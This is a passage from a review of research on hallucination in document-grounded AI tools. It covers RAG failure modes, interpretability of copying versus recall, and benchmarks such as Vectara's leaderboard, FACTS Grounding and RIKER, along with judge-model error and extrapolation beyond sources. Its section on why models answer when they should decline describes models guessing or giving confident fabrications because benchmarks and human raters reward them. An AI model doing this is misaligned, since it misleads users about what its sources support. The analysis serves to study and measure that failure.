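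A model can depart from a document even when the document's subject is absent from its training data, as with the minutes of a private meeting. If the model has learned what minutes usually look like, it can make up a plausible name for the chair.

*MemoReason* comes close to testing this version of the argument, because the people and places in its altered documents do not exist. Claude still got 7.7 percent of the questions wrong. Tighidet and colleagues checked Claude's wrong answers to reasoning questions that depended on the altered details, and only 2 percent matched the real-world answer, so most of those mistakes can't have come from recalling the original fact. Some were probably arithmetic or date errors rather than inventions, but a wrong sum that a tool attributes to a document is also unsupported.

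The argument does support the more modest conclusion that putting the answer in the model's input, and telling the model to use it, makes a correct answer much more likely.

### Evidence that the search found and the model did not use

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to separate failures of search from failures to use what the search found. They broke 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into smaller ones, which they call facets. A question about which of two writers was born first, for example, becomes two facets, one for each birth date. For each of about 35,000 facets, a search retrieved five passages. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B) then answered the facet in three modes:

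- strict: use only the passages, and decline if they do not clearly support an answer
- soft: use the passages and general knowledge
- no retrieval: answer from memory, without passages

Comparing the modes, Elchafei and colleagues put each facet in one of five categories.

| Category | What happened | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
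| Misalignment | The passages were on topic but contradicted or did not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | Strict mode failed, but soft mode or memory alone succeeded | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | Memory alone failed, but strict mode succeeded | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three modes succeeded | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models override good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find any, and they call this a fundamental limitation of the architecture. The figures don't justify conclusions this strong, because strict mode may fail when the passages are on topic but lack the answer, and the facet still counts as overridden. In the study's worked example, one facet is whether the football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. The model declined to answer in strict mode and answered correctly in soft mode. Elchafei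 and colleagues class this as overridden evidence, but they also note that the passages didn't fully support the answer, in which case the model was right to decline.

Differences between the models also count against the conclusion. On the medical facets, "failure" accounted for 20.6 percent of Gemini's results and 0.2 percent of GPT-4o mini's. The same search method supplied the passages for both, so the category must partly reflect how each model responded.

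The scores for whole questions show more clearly that strict mode gave up many correct answers. Elchafei and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with a reference answer. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.41 in strict mode, 0.61 in soft mode and 0.43 from memory alone. On medical questions that required complex reasoning, Gemini scored 0.18, 0.36 and 0.34. Justified refusals lower the strict scores, and correct answers score well whether or not the passages support them. The scores therefore don't show whether soft mode was any more faithful. It probably wasn't, since its prompt allowed outside knowledge.

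Providing passages sometimes caused a model to miss a question it had answered correctly without them. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory when asked about the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier. When given passages, it answered "Bosnian" in soft mode and declined to answer in strict mode.

### How a model loses a passage that is in its input

Even when the input contains the right passage, a model may fail to use it. Mala and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often missed evidence in the middle of long inputs, and in benchmarks, fabrication has risen with document length. A model can also blend passages. Suppose one bus report counts journeys and another counts boardings, so a journey with one change counts once in the first report and twice in the second. An answer that takes the 2018 figure from one and the 2019 figure from the other will describe a change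 in ridership that appears in neither report.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of these departures inside a small model, Llama 2 7B. Such a model computes each token through a series of layers, each with two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, and some of them, known as copying heads, pass it along largely unchanged. Feed-forward networks add associations that the model stored in training. Both add to the same running list of numbers, which the model uses after the last layer to compute the probabilities for the next token, so copying from the documents and recall from memory both influence every word.

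Sun and colleagues measured the two influences separately. For copying, they compared the document tokens each attention head focused on most with the token the model was writing. For recall, they measured how much each feed-forward network changed the model's predictions for the next token. In responses that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower copying scores on average than in unmarked responses, and the feed-forward networks in later layers had higher recall scores. Most often, the heads had attended to the right passage and the model lost the information afterwards.

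To find out whether this was a cause or just a symptom, Sun and colleagues disrupted the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Each change made faithful responses less probable, and by more than the same change made to other components. They then combined the measurements into a hallucination score:

score = α × recall − β × copying

where α and β are positive weights. Given one hallucinated response and one faithful response from Llama 2 7B, the best version of this score ranked the hallucinated one higher about 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They also built a method that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late networks whenever the score gets too high. Judged by GPT-4o, it reduced hallucinations to some extent.

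Later work complicates this account. Li and colleagues (2025), as described in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), found that heads favoring the context and heads favoring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably. The *MemoReason* results also suggest that not every error comes from memory overriding the document. They fit better with another finding in *ReDeEP*, that the model copied from the documents more accurately when it already knew the right answer.

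People who use commercial tools can't adjust attention heads, but they can ask the model to write out the relevant evidence before it answers. This probably helps because the evidence is then right next to the answer. *Minimizing Factual Inconsistency and Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a system that writes a rationale from the documents, verifies it, and then answers from the rationale alone. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, 56.7 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were faithful without retrieval, 72.4 percent with ordinary retrieval, and 86.5 percent with the verified rationale. Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026), in *Reason and Verify*, similarly tie each part of an answer to a specific passage of evidence. These methods require generating and checking extra text for every answer.

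### Why models answer when they should decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so the model should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer cost c points. Guessing would then pay only when

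p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing "I don't know", because a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others. Until that happens, giving a model permission to decline may not be enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

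Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so their argument is about truth rather than faithfulness to sources, though they state that it covers models with search and retrieval. Their point about grading applies well to faithfulness too. The models that Joren and colleagues tested answered at least 35 percent of questions correctly when given insufficient context, and a benchmark that scores only correctness gives credit for those answers. Developers who train a model to score well on such a benchmark are training it to go beyond its sources.

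Their analysis of the first stage of training applies less well to models that have been given documents. It implies, for example, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only that stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model given a document that contains the birthday doesn't need to remember it.

Human preferences also push models to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on all possible inputs. The result doesn't give an error rate, and it has little bearing on the ordinary case where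 the answer is in the document. The same article cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. Joren and colleagues use this kind of signal to decide when a model should decline to answer.

The direct response is to train models to decline more often, but the results are mixed. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. These models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined. In some cases, Mistral 3 declined more often but gave fewer correct answers. Training for a narrow task can achieve more. With the verified-rationale system from 2023, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B gave faithful answers to 70.8 percent of PubMedQA questions, compared with 27.2 percent for the original model.

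### Checking an answer after writing it

Another remedy is a second pass that compares the answer with the passages. Filice and colleagues define a task for this, which they call Answering with Faithfulness. Given a question q and passages P, a system M must produce

M(q, P) = (a, v)

where a is the answer, and v is 1 if the system predicts that the passages support the answer and 0 if it predicts that they don't. When v is 0, a tool might decline, or pass the question to a larger model.

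Filice and colleagues score such systems on precision, the share of approved answers that are faithful, and on recall, the number of faithful answers approved divided by the number of questions the passages can answer. Suppose a user asks 100 questions about the bus reports, and the retrieved passages contain the answers to 80. The model answers 70 of those faithfully, and the checker approves 65 of these answers, along with 5 unfaithful ones. Precision is 65 out of 70 approved answers, or 93 percent, so one approved answer in 14 is unfaithful. Recall is 65 out of 80 answerable questions, or 81 percent. The user misses 15 available answers, 10 because the model failed to give them and 5 because the checker blocked them.

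Filice and colleagues tested several methods on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 37.0 | 58.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Answer, with permission to decline | 29.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Check the passages, then answer | 37.5 | 59.4 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
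| Answer, then check the answer | 41.6 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Reason about the passages, then answer | 56.7 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Reason, answer, then check the answer | 59.0 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Allowing models to decline to answer raised the large models' scores by about four points but lowered Llama 3B's by nearly eight, apparently because the small model refused many questions it could have answered. Reasoning about the passages first helped the small model enormously but barely helped the large ones. For every model, checking the finished answer worked better than checking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer, plausibly because a finished answer gives the checker a specific claim to look for. When Filice and colleagues replaced the sufficiency verdict in Joren and colleagues' method with their own check, the trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions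 answered improved for every model they tried.

For the large models, the full combination scored only about one point higher than simply allowing the model to decline to answer. Even that gain may be overstated, because each checker used the threshold that scored best on the test questions themselves. A checker's larger advantage is that its threshold can be adjusted, which isn't possible when the model is simply allowed to decline. A hospital, for example, could set the threshold high and accept more refusals.

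How a tool handles rejected answers also matters. Filice and colleagues tested models on a set of biomedical questions, only half of which could be answered from the passages. Replacing rejected answers with answers from the model's memory improved Llama 70B's accuracy by 10.4 percent. This would be an odd fix for a source-grounded tool, because the replacement answers don't come from the sources.

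These tests used questions with a single short answer that one passage could supply. Longer answers are harder to check because the passages may support only part of them. The checker that Filice and colleagues used for their smaller models also compares the answer with each passage separately. It could therefore reject a correct calculation of the fall in bus ridership from 2018 to 2019 if each year's figure came from a different report.

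*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models can check answers against long documents but are too slow and expensive for interactive use. Small classifiers are fast but can read only a limited amount of text, so they often miss evidence in the parts that the software cuts off.

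## How often answers contain unsupported statements on benchmarks

Published rates of unsupported statements run from zero to more than 85 percent, even for models released within a year or two of each other. The spread comes partly from the models and partly from the tests. Models summarize articles for Vectara's leaderboard; write long answers to requests about a document for Google's FACTS Grounding; and answer questions, some of which the documents can't answer, for RIKER. All three tests put the documents directly into the model's input, so they don't measure errors caused by a search missing the right passage.

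### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara sells software for searching company documents and answering questions from them, a hallucination detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), and a program that corrects hallucinations. Its public leaderboard uses HHEM to rank models by hallucination rate, and Vectara offers the detector and the correction program at the end of the post that launched the leaderboard's current version. The company gains when hallucination looks common and when HHEM looks like the natural way to measure it, so it matters whether people would agree with HHEM's scores.

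For each article, Vectara tells the model to write a summary using only the passage, with the instructions "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the article. HHEM, a classifier, then compares the summary with the article and produces a score between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is

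summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries the model wrote

A summary with one wrong date and a summary with six invented paragraphs both count once, as long as both score below 0.5.

The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model says it is unable to summarize. Vectara reports the share of articles each model did summarize separately, as its answer rate. Suppose one model refuses the 100 hardest of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 45 of the remaining 900. Its hallucination rate is 5 percent. A second model that also hallucinates in 45 of those 900, but summarizes the 100 hardest too and hallucinates in 30 of them, has a rate of 7.5 percent, even though it did equally well on the articles both models summarized. To limit this effect, the launch rankings include only models that summarized at least 95 percent of the articles.

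The current version of Vectara's leaderboard dates from November 2025. The older one used 1,000 mostly short articles, and by August 2025 the best models on it had hallucination rates of 0.6 to 0.7 percent, according to the copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. So many models scored near the top that the leaderboard no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced the articles with over 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields that include law, medicine and finance. It classes about half of them as complex, including one from an electronic device's manual that explains which pins determine how the device starts up.

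On the new articles, the lowest rate at launch was 3.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model. Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 were all above 10 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The jump in the best rate, from 0.6 to 3.3 percent, probably came mostly from the articles, because Vectara had changed the prompt only slightly. Within the new set, rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

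The articles are not public. This keeps developers from training their models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples. Each consists of a document, an instruction to answer only from that document, and a human-written request. In one example, a document of about 1,100 tokens describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the request asks how they work and what they will mean for current window cleaners. The requests call for long answers, and Google told the writers to avoid anything that required creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Google also makes Gemini Notebook and the Gemini models that the benchmark ranks, and its subsidiary Kaggle runs the evaluations.

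A response must address the request, and the document or the request must support every claim in it that needs support. Without the first requirement, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the company's annual report but doesn't help the user. The 2024 version of the benchmark rejected such answers before checking support, while the current version checks support first. Both versions require an answer to pass both tests.

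Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, apply the tests, and the benchmark averages their verdicts. Google DeepMind (2025) made this version part of a larger suite in December 2025, alongside tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Headlines usually quote the average over all four, on which Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8. For source-grounded tools the grounding score is the relevant one, and Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on that. These are some of the grounding scores that Cheng and colleagues report, as the percentage of responses that passed:

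| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

Most of the scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied.

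The four highest-scoring models all come from Google and OpenAI, the companies that supplied the judges, and two of them are the judges themselves. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because earlier research found that models favor their own output. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias between Google and OpenAI, but it doesn't protect Anthropic or xAI, which have no model on the panel. Favoritism can't explain the whole ranking, though, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last.

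### RIKER

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) scores answers by fixed rules instead of using a judge model. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells software that businesses use to run AI models on their own data. The paper's method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented people, organizations and facts, which a program inserts into document templates. Because the documents come from the database, the correct answer to every question is known in advance, and a program can score the replies. New documents can be generated at any time, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

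RIKER has three groups of questions. Some ask for a fact from a single document. Others require combining documents, for example to count or add things up. The rest are traps with no answer. A trap may ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that one document lacks. With a set of bus reports, a trap could ask about route 14 when the city has no route 14, or about route 9's weekend timetable when the report on route 9 doesn't give one. The only correct response is that the documents don't contain the answer. Roig calls the share of traps that a model gets wrong its fabrication rate.

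Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with documents totaling 32,000 tokens, little more than one of the 20,000-word bus reports. Roig also tested 26 of these models at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000 tokens, or seven to eight reports. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate, in percent, that Roig measured for some of the models at each length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
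|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions at the shortest length. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Of the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the 70-billion version did worst.

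The most quoted result is that every model's fabrication rate exceeded 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, but only 11 models took that test. They included just one, Qwen3 Next, of the five models that had stayed under 10 percent at 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, doesn't support inputs that long. Comparing each model with itself at different lengths gives better evidence that longer inputs increase fabrication. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 models and fell for 7. The size of the change varied widely. MiniMax M2 barely changed, while GLM 4.6 went from 7 percent at the shortest length to 70 percent at the longest. A model that accepts long inputs may therefore be unreliable with them, and a buyer can't predict which models will be from their performance on short documents.

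Finding facts and refusing to invent them turned out to be different abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 percent of the single-document questions at a context length of 32,000 tokens, but it fabricated answers to about half of the questions about things that were not in the documents. A reviewer who asks a tool only about things that are in the documents will miss this weakness.

Roig also tested the common advice to set temperature to zero for factual work. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. In 53 percent of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, some higher setting produced less fabrication. The differences were usually small, and much smaller than the differences between models.

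RIKER doesn't count mistakes on questions that combine documents as fabrication. Roig reports them separately because they may come from bad arithmetic or an overlooked document. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93 percent of these questions right at 32,000 tokens of context and 61 percent at 200,000. If someone asked a notebook how many of its 50 reports mention school timetables, a wrong count of this kind would look no different from an invention.

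RIKER's documents are tidier than real ones because they come from templates, and Roig tested no closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a smaller test on a page last updated in August 2026, covers some of these. It asked models 204 questions, each about a figure that does not exist in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.6 percent. A perfect score on 204 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The best closed models of mid-2026 thus seem to fail rarely on this kind of question, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4 percent.

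### How well automatic judges agree with people

Scores on Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding depend on the accuracy of the software that does the scoring. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that this version of the classifier detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but those are old models and the company was testing its own product. Bao and colleagues found that even the best detectors they tried were right only about half the time on *FaithBench*, their collection of hard summaries. They had picked passages on which detectors disagreed, so detectors surely do better on ordinary summaries, where the errors are often obvious. But strong models seldom make obvious errors, so a leaderboard of strong models consists increasingly of hard cases.

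*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara, describes FaithJudge, a method meant to bring automatic scores closer to human ones. It uses articles for which people have already marked the hallucinations in several models' summaries. To score a new summary of one of these articles, FaithJudge gives a language model the article, the earlier summaries and the human annotations. If annotators marked an error where another model turned "considered closing" into "closed", for instance, the judge can check the new summary for the same mistake. FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably better than existing automatic methods did, including classifiers like HHEM.

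FaithJudge works only on articles that people have labeled, so it can't check an answer about a document that a user has just uploaded. In a selection of models from its leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.3 percent, and GPT-4o's was 15.9 percent.

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had labeled. The accuracy, precision and recall they report for each judge are enough to calculate how the judges err. These figures imply that people labeled 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges decided as shown below. "Old" marks the three judges of the 2024 version with their original prompt, and "new" marks the two current judges with the revised prompt.

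| Judge | Grounded responses it approved (of 252) | Ungrounded responses it caught (of 68) | Share of all responses it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 249 | 10 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 223 | 20 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 198 | 19 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 210 | 33 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 183 | 46 | 64% |

People approved 79 percent of the responses. The old judges approved 86 percent on average and the new ones 70 percent, so replacing the judges lowered the score of the same responses by 16 points. This probably explains why the benchmark's best score fell from 83.6 percent in December 2024, as Google DeepMind reported at the time, to 74.2 percent a year later on the same requests. Models are unlikely to have become less faithful in that year, and the change of judges had a large enough effect to account for the entire drop.

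The new judges are better at catching ungrounded responses, which is presumably why Google chose them, but they also reject many grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 17 percent of the grounded responses and GPT-5 rejected 27 percent. If those rates held for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would be close to the maximum. This estimate is rough, because human raters also mislabel some responses and the judges' error rates may vary between models. Still, a grounding score of 69 doesn't mean that 31 percent of a model's answers contain unsupported statements.

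More generally, suppose a judge catches a share s of the bad answers and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate will be

measured rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

When e is small, the second term dominates. If a judge catches 80 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones, a model with a true error rate of 2 percent would get a measured rate of 6.5 percent. Three-quarters of the answers marked as bad would actually be good. As models improve, a fixed judge becomes less useful for measuring how they differ.

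Roig says he built RIKER partly because judge models are unreliable. He cites a framework that identified twelve biases in them, and a test in which scores from RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures for RAG systems, had a correlation of only 0.55 with human evaluations. RIKER's fixed rules avoid those biases, but they work only for questions with short answers that a program can look up, so the method doesn't extend to a two-page summary.

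### Why the figures disagree

Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6 percent of Vectara's summaries and failed 31 percent of the FACTS requests. Part of the difference comes from judge error and from the second FACTS test, which fails even a fully supported answer if it doesn't serve the request. The number of claims per answer also matters because both benchmarks score whole responses. The one that calls for longer answers will have a higher rate even if each claim is no more likely to be unsupported. Each RIKER trap calls for only one thing, so its rates aren't raised in this way. The median model's 25 percent fabrication rate on RIKER is therefore worse than it looks beside the other two benchmarks' rates.

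On the other hand, every RIKER trap is a question that the documents can't answer, and users don't ask only such questions. Let u be the share of a user's questions that the documents can't answer, f the model's fabrication rate on those, and e its error rate on the rest. The user will see an overall error rate of

u × f + (1 − u) × e

If f is 25 percent and e is 2 percent, someone who has read the documents and asks about something missing from them once in twenty questions will see errors in about 3 percent of answers. With the same model, someone exploring an unfamiliar collection that lacks answers to half their questions will see errors in 13.5 percent. Vectara's leaderboard provides little information about f, because a summary always has a text to summarize, and its treatment of refusals can't reward a model for declining when it should.

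The benchmarks also test different input lengths. Vectara's articles and Google's documents are at most 32,000 tokens long, which is the shortest setting in RIKER. NotebookLM's chat has had a million-token window since 2025, five times the greatest length that Roig tested.

No published rate can therefore be treated as a grounded model's overall hallucination rate. The rates are more useful for comparing two models on the same test, and readers can choose the test closest to their own work: Vectara's for short summaries, FACTS Grounding for long answers to a specific request, and RIKER for whether a model reports that the requested information is missing from the documents.

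### Why some reasoning models score worse on summaries

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are usually better at difficult tasks. But Vectara noted that several well-known reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10 percent on its new leaderboard, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate. People have taken this to mean that reasoning makes models less faithful to their sources, but it could also mean that the test penalizes something readers would accept.

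Vectara's prompt forbids inference. Of the sample sentences about Harwick's buses, "Ridership fell by 10 percent" is a valid inference and "The higher fare contributed to the fall" is an invalid one. A model that often makes inferences will probably produce more of both kinds. HHEM gives each summary a single score, so the leaderboard can't show which kind lowered a model's score. A model that keeps to the article's own phrases avoids both. In the tests by Rashkin and colleagues, a system that only copied sentences passed almost every time.

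Human labels suggest that the distinction matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in Bao and colleagues' ranking when they added cases that many readers would accept, and Ding and colleagues found more unclear sentences than unfaithful ones in GPT-5's summaries. A strict classifier might flag many of the unclear sentences. But the unfaithful ones were real errors, so valid inferences can't account for everything a classifier would flag.

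Summary length may also contribute. The prompt allows summaries of up to a fifth of the article's length, or 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article. A model that uses the full allowance makes many more claims than one that writes a single paragraph, and one bad claim can be enough to push the summary below the threshold. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but does not adjust the rates for it.

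Reasoning models don't consistently do badly on other tests, as they should if reasoning itself made models unfaithful. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, which relies on human labels, a 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.8 percent, lower than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o (15.9 percent) and Llama 3.3 70B (16.4 percent). HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked 37 models on a mixture of factual errors and departures from the supplied context, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 by 24 points, but OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored lower than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 also beat the smaller GPT-5 mini on that test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

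Probably, some reasoning models, including o3, do make claims their documents don't support, and Vectara's ranking also penalizes others for making valid inferences and writing more. Separating these effects would require running one model on the same articles with its reasoning switched on and off, and having people label every sentence the classifier flagged.

The strict score is still the right one for some users. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract and tells the tool not to infer anything has reason to object even to a correct inference. But a transport planner who asks why ridership fell wants the tool to connect the fare increase in one report with the timetable change in another, and a model chosen for its low hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard may be worse at that.

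## Extrapolation beyond what the sources say

Extrapolation means stating a conclusion, characterization or generalization that is stronger than the documents warrant. An extrapolated claim starts from something in the documents, whereas an invention adds material they never supplied. Unlike a valid inference, an extrapolation can be false even if the documents are true. Of the sample sentences about Harwick, the one about a 10 percent fall is a valid inference and the one about older passengers is an invention. "The higher fare contributed" is an extrapolation because it omits the passage's "may have".

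If c is a claim in the documents D and s is the tool's version of it, the typical case is

s ⊨ c, but D does not imply s

The tool's version contains everything in the original claim and adds something. This makes extrapolation hard to notice, because a reader who looks up the passage finds the same fare, the same fall and the same survey. Here are invented examples of the main forms:

| Form | In the document | In the answer |
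|---|---|---|
| Attribution drift | Councillor Ortiz called the fare increase a mistake. | The fare increase was a mistake. |
| Unsupported purpose or audience | (No stated readership) | The report, written for transport planners, describes the fall. |
| Dropped hedge | Lower fares might bring passengers back. | Lower fares would bring passengers back. |
| Sample finding stated as a general truth | Of 400 route 9 passengers surveyed, 240 now ride less. | Most bus passengers ride less after a fare increase. |
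| Correlation stated as cause | Ridership fell in the year the fare rose. | The fare increase reduced ridership. |

Attribution drift doesn't quite fit the formula, since "the fare increase was a mistake" does not imply that Ortiz called it one. The answer omits who made the claim, so the reader can't judge whether to believe that person. The "according to" test from Rashkin and colleagues catches this error, because if the report only quotes Ortiz, it is false that "according to the report, the fare increase was a mistake." A made-up readership is the form closest to invention, since it may be based only on the document's style.

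*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how a restrained answer would avoid presenting correlation as cause. It would state that the evidence can't establish a cause, explain why (for example, another factor changed at the same time), and suggest what further evidence would help. For Harwick, it might mention that school timetables also changed that year and propose comparing routes that carry pupils with routes that don't.

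### Three tools and 300 documents about TikTok

The study most relevant to source-grounded tools comes from journalism research. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries, ranging from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a request for those arguments point by point from one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. In July and August 2025, they ran the queries on NotebookLM, ChatGPT (with GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplying 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so they did not test it on the full set.

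One of the three researchers then checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them. The rate was 13 percent for NotebookLM (2 of 15 responses) and 40 percent for each of the other two tools.

The researchers started with an existing list of error types, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but classified nearly every error as "miscellaneous". Most were overconfident interpretations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the text indicated either. They also turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a statement of fact about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way. All three tools made these kinds of errors.

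Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". This is a little too strong, because several of the errors they found contained fabricated quotations. They also don't report how many errors were attribution drift and how many were made-up audiences.

According to the paper's methods section, ChatGPT gave 10 responses (five queries at two sizes) and Gemini gave 15 (five queries at three sizes), but the results section reports 4 bad responses out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT. The labels were almost certainly swapped. The paper reports an average of 4 errors per bad response for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini had 6 bad responses and ChatGPT had 4, the total is 36 errors (24 for Gemini, 6 for NotebookLM and 6 for ChatGPT), which matches the paper's figure of "5 (14%)" alarming errors. With the printed counts,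 the total would be 31, and 5 would be 16 percent. The mistake doesn't affect the rates of bad responses, since 4 out of 10 and 6 out of 15 are both 40 percent.

Small samples are a bigger problem. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. For a share p of n responses, the 95 percent interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

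NotebookLM made unsupported statements in 2 of 15 responses (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 38 percent), and ChatGPT and Gemini made them in a combined 10 of 25 (23 to 59 percent). If those twelve responses had fallen at random among the 40, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer about 7 percent of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini often made unsupported statements on this task, but only weak evidence that NotebookLM did better. It can't establish that NotebookLM was three times as reliable.

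Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the responses as independent. ChatGPT and Gemini both failed one query, which asked them to compare the Supreme Court case with a newspaper article, at every size they were given. That query accounts for five of their ten bad responses. A different fifth query could have considerably changed how the tools compared.

The 36 errors also clustered in 12 of the 40 responses. If they had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 24.

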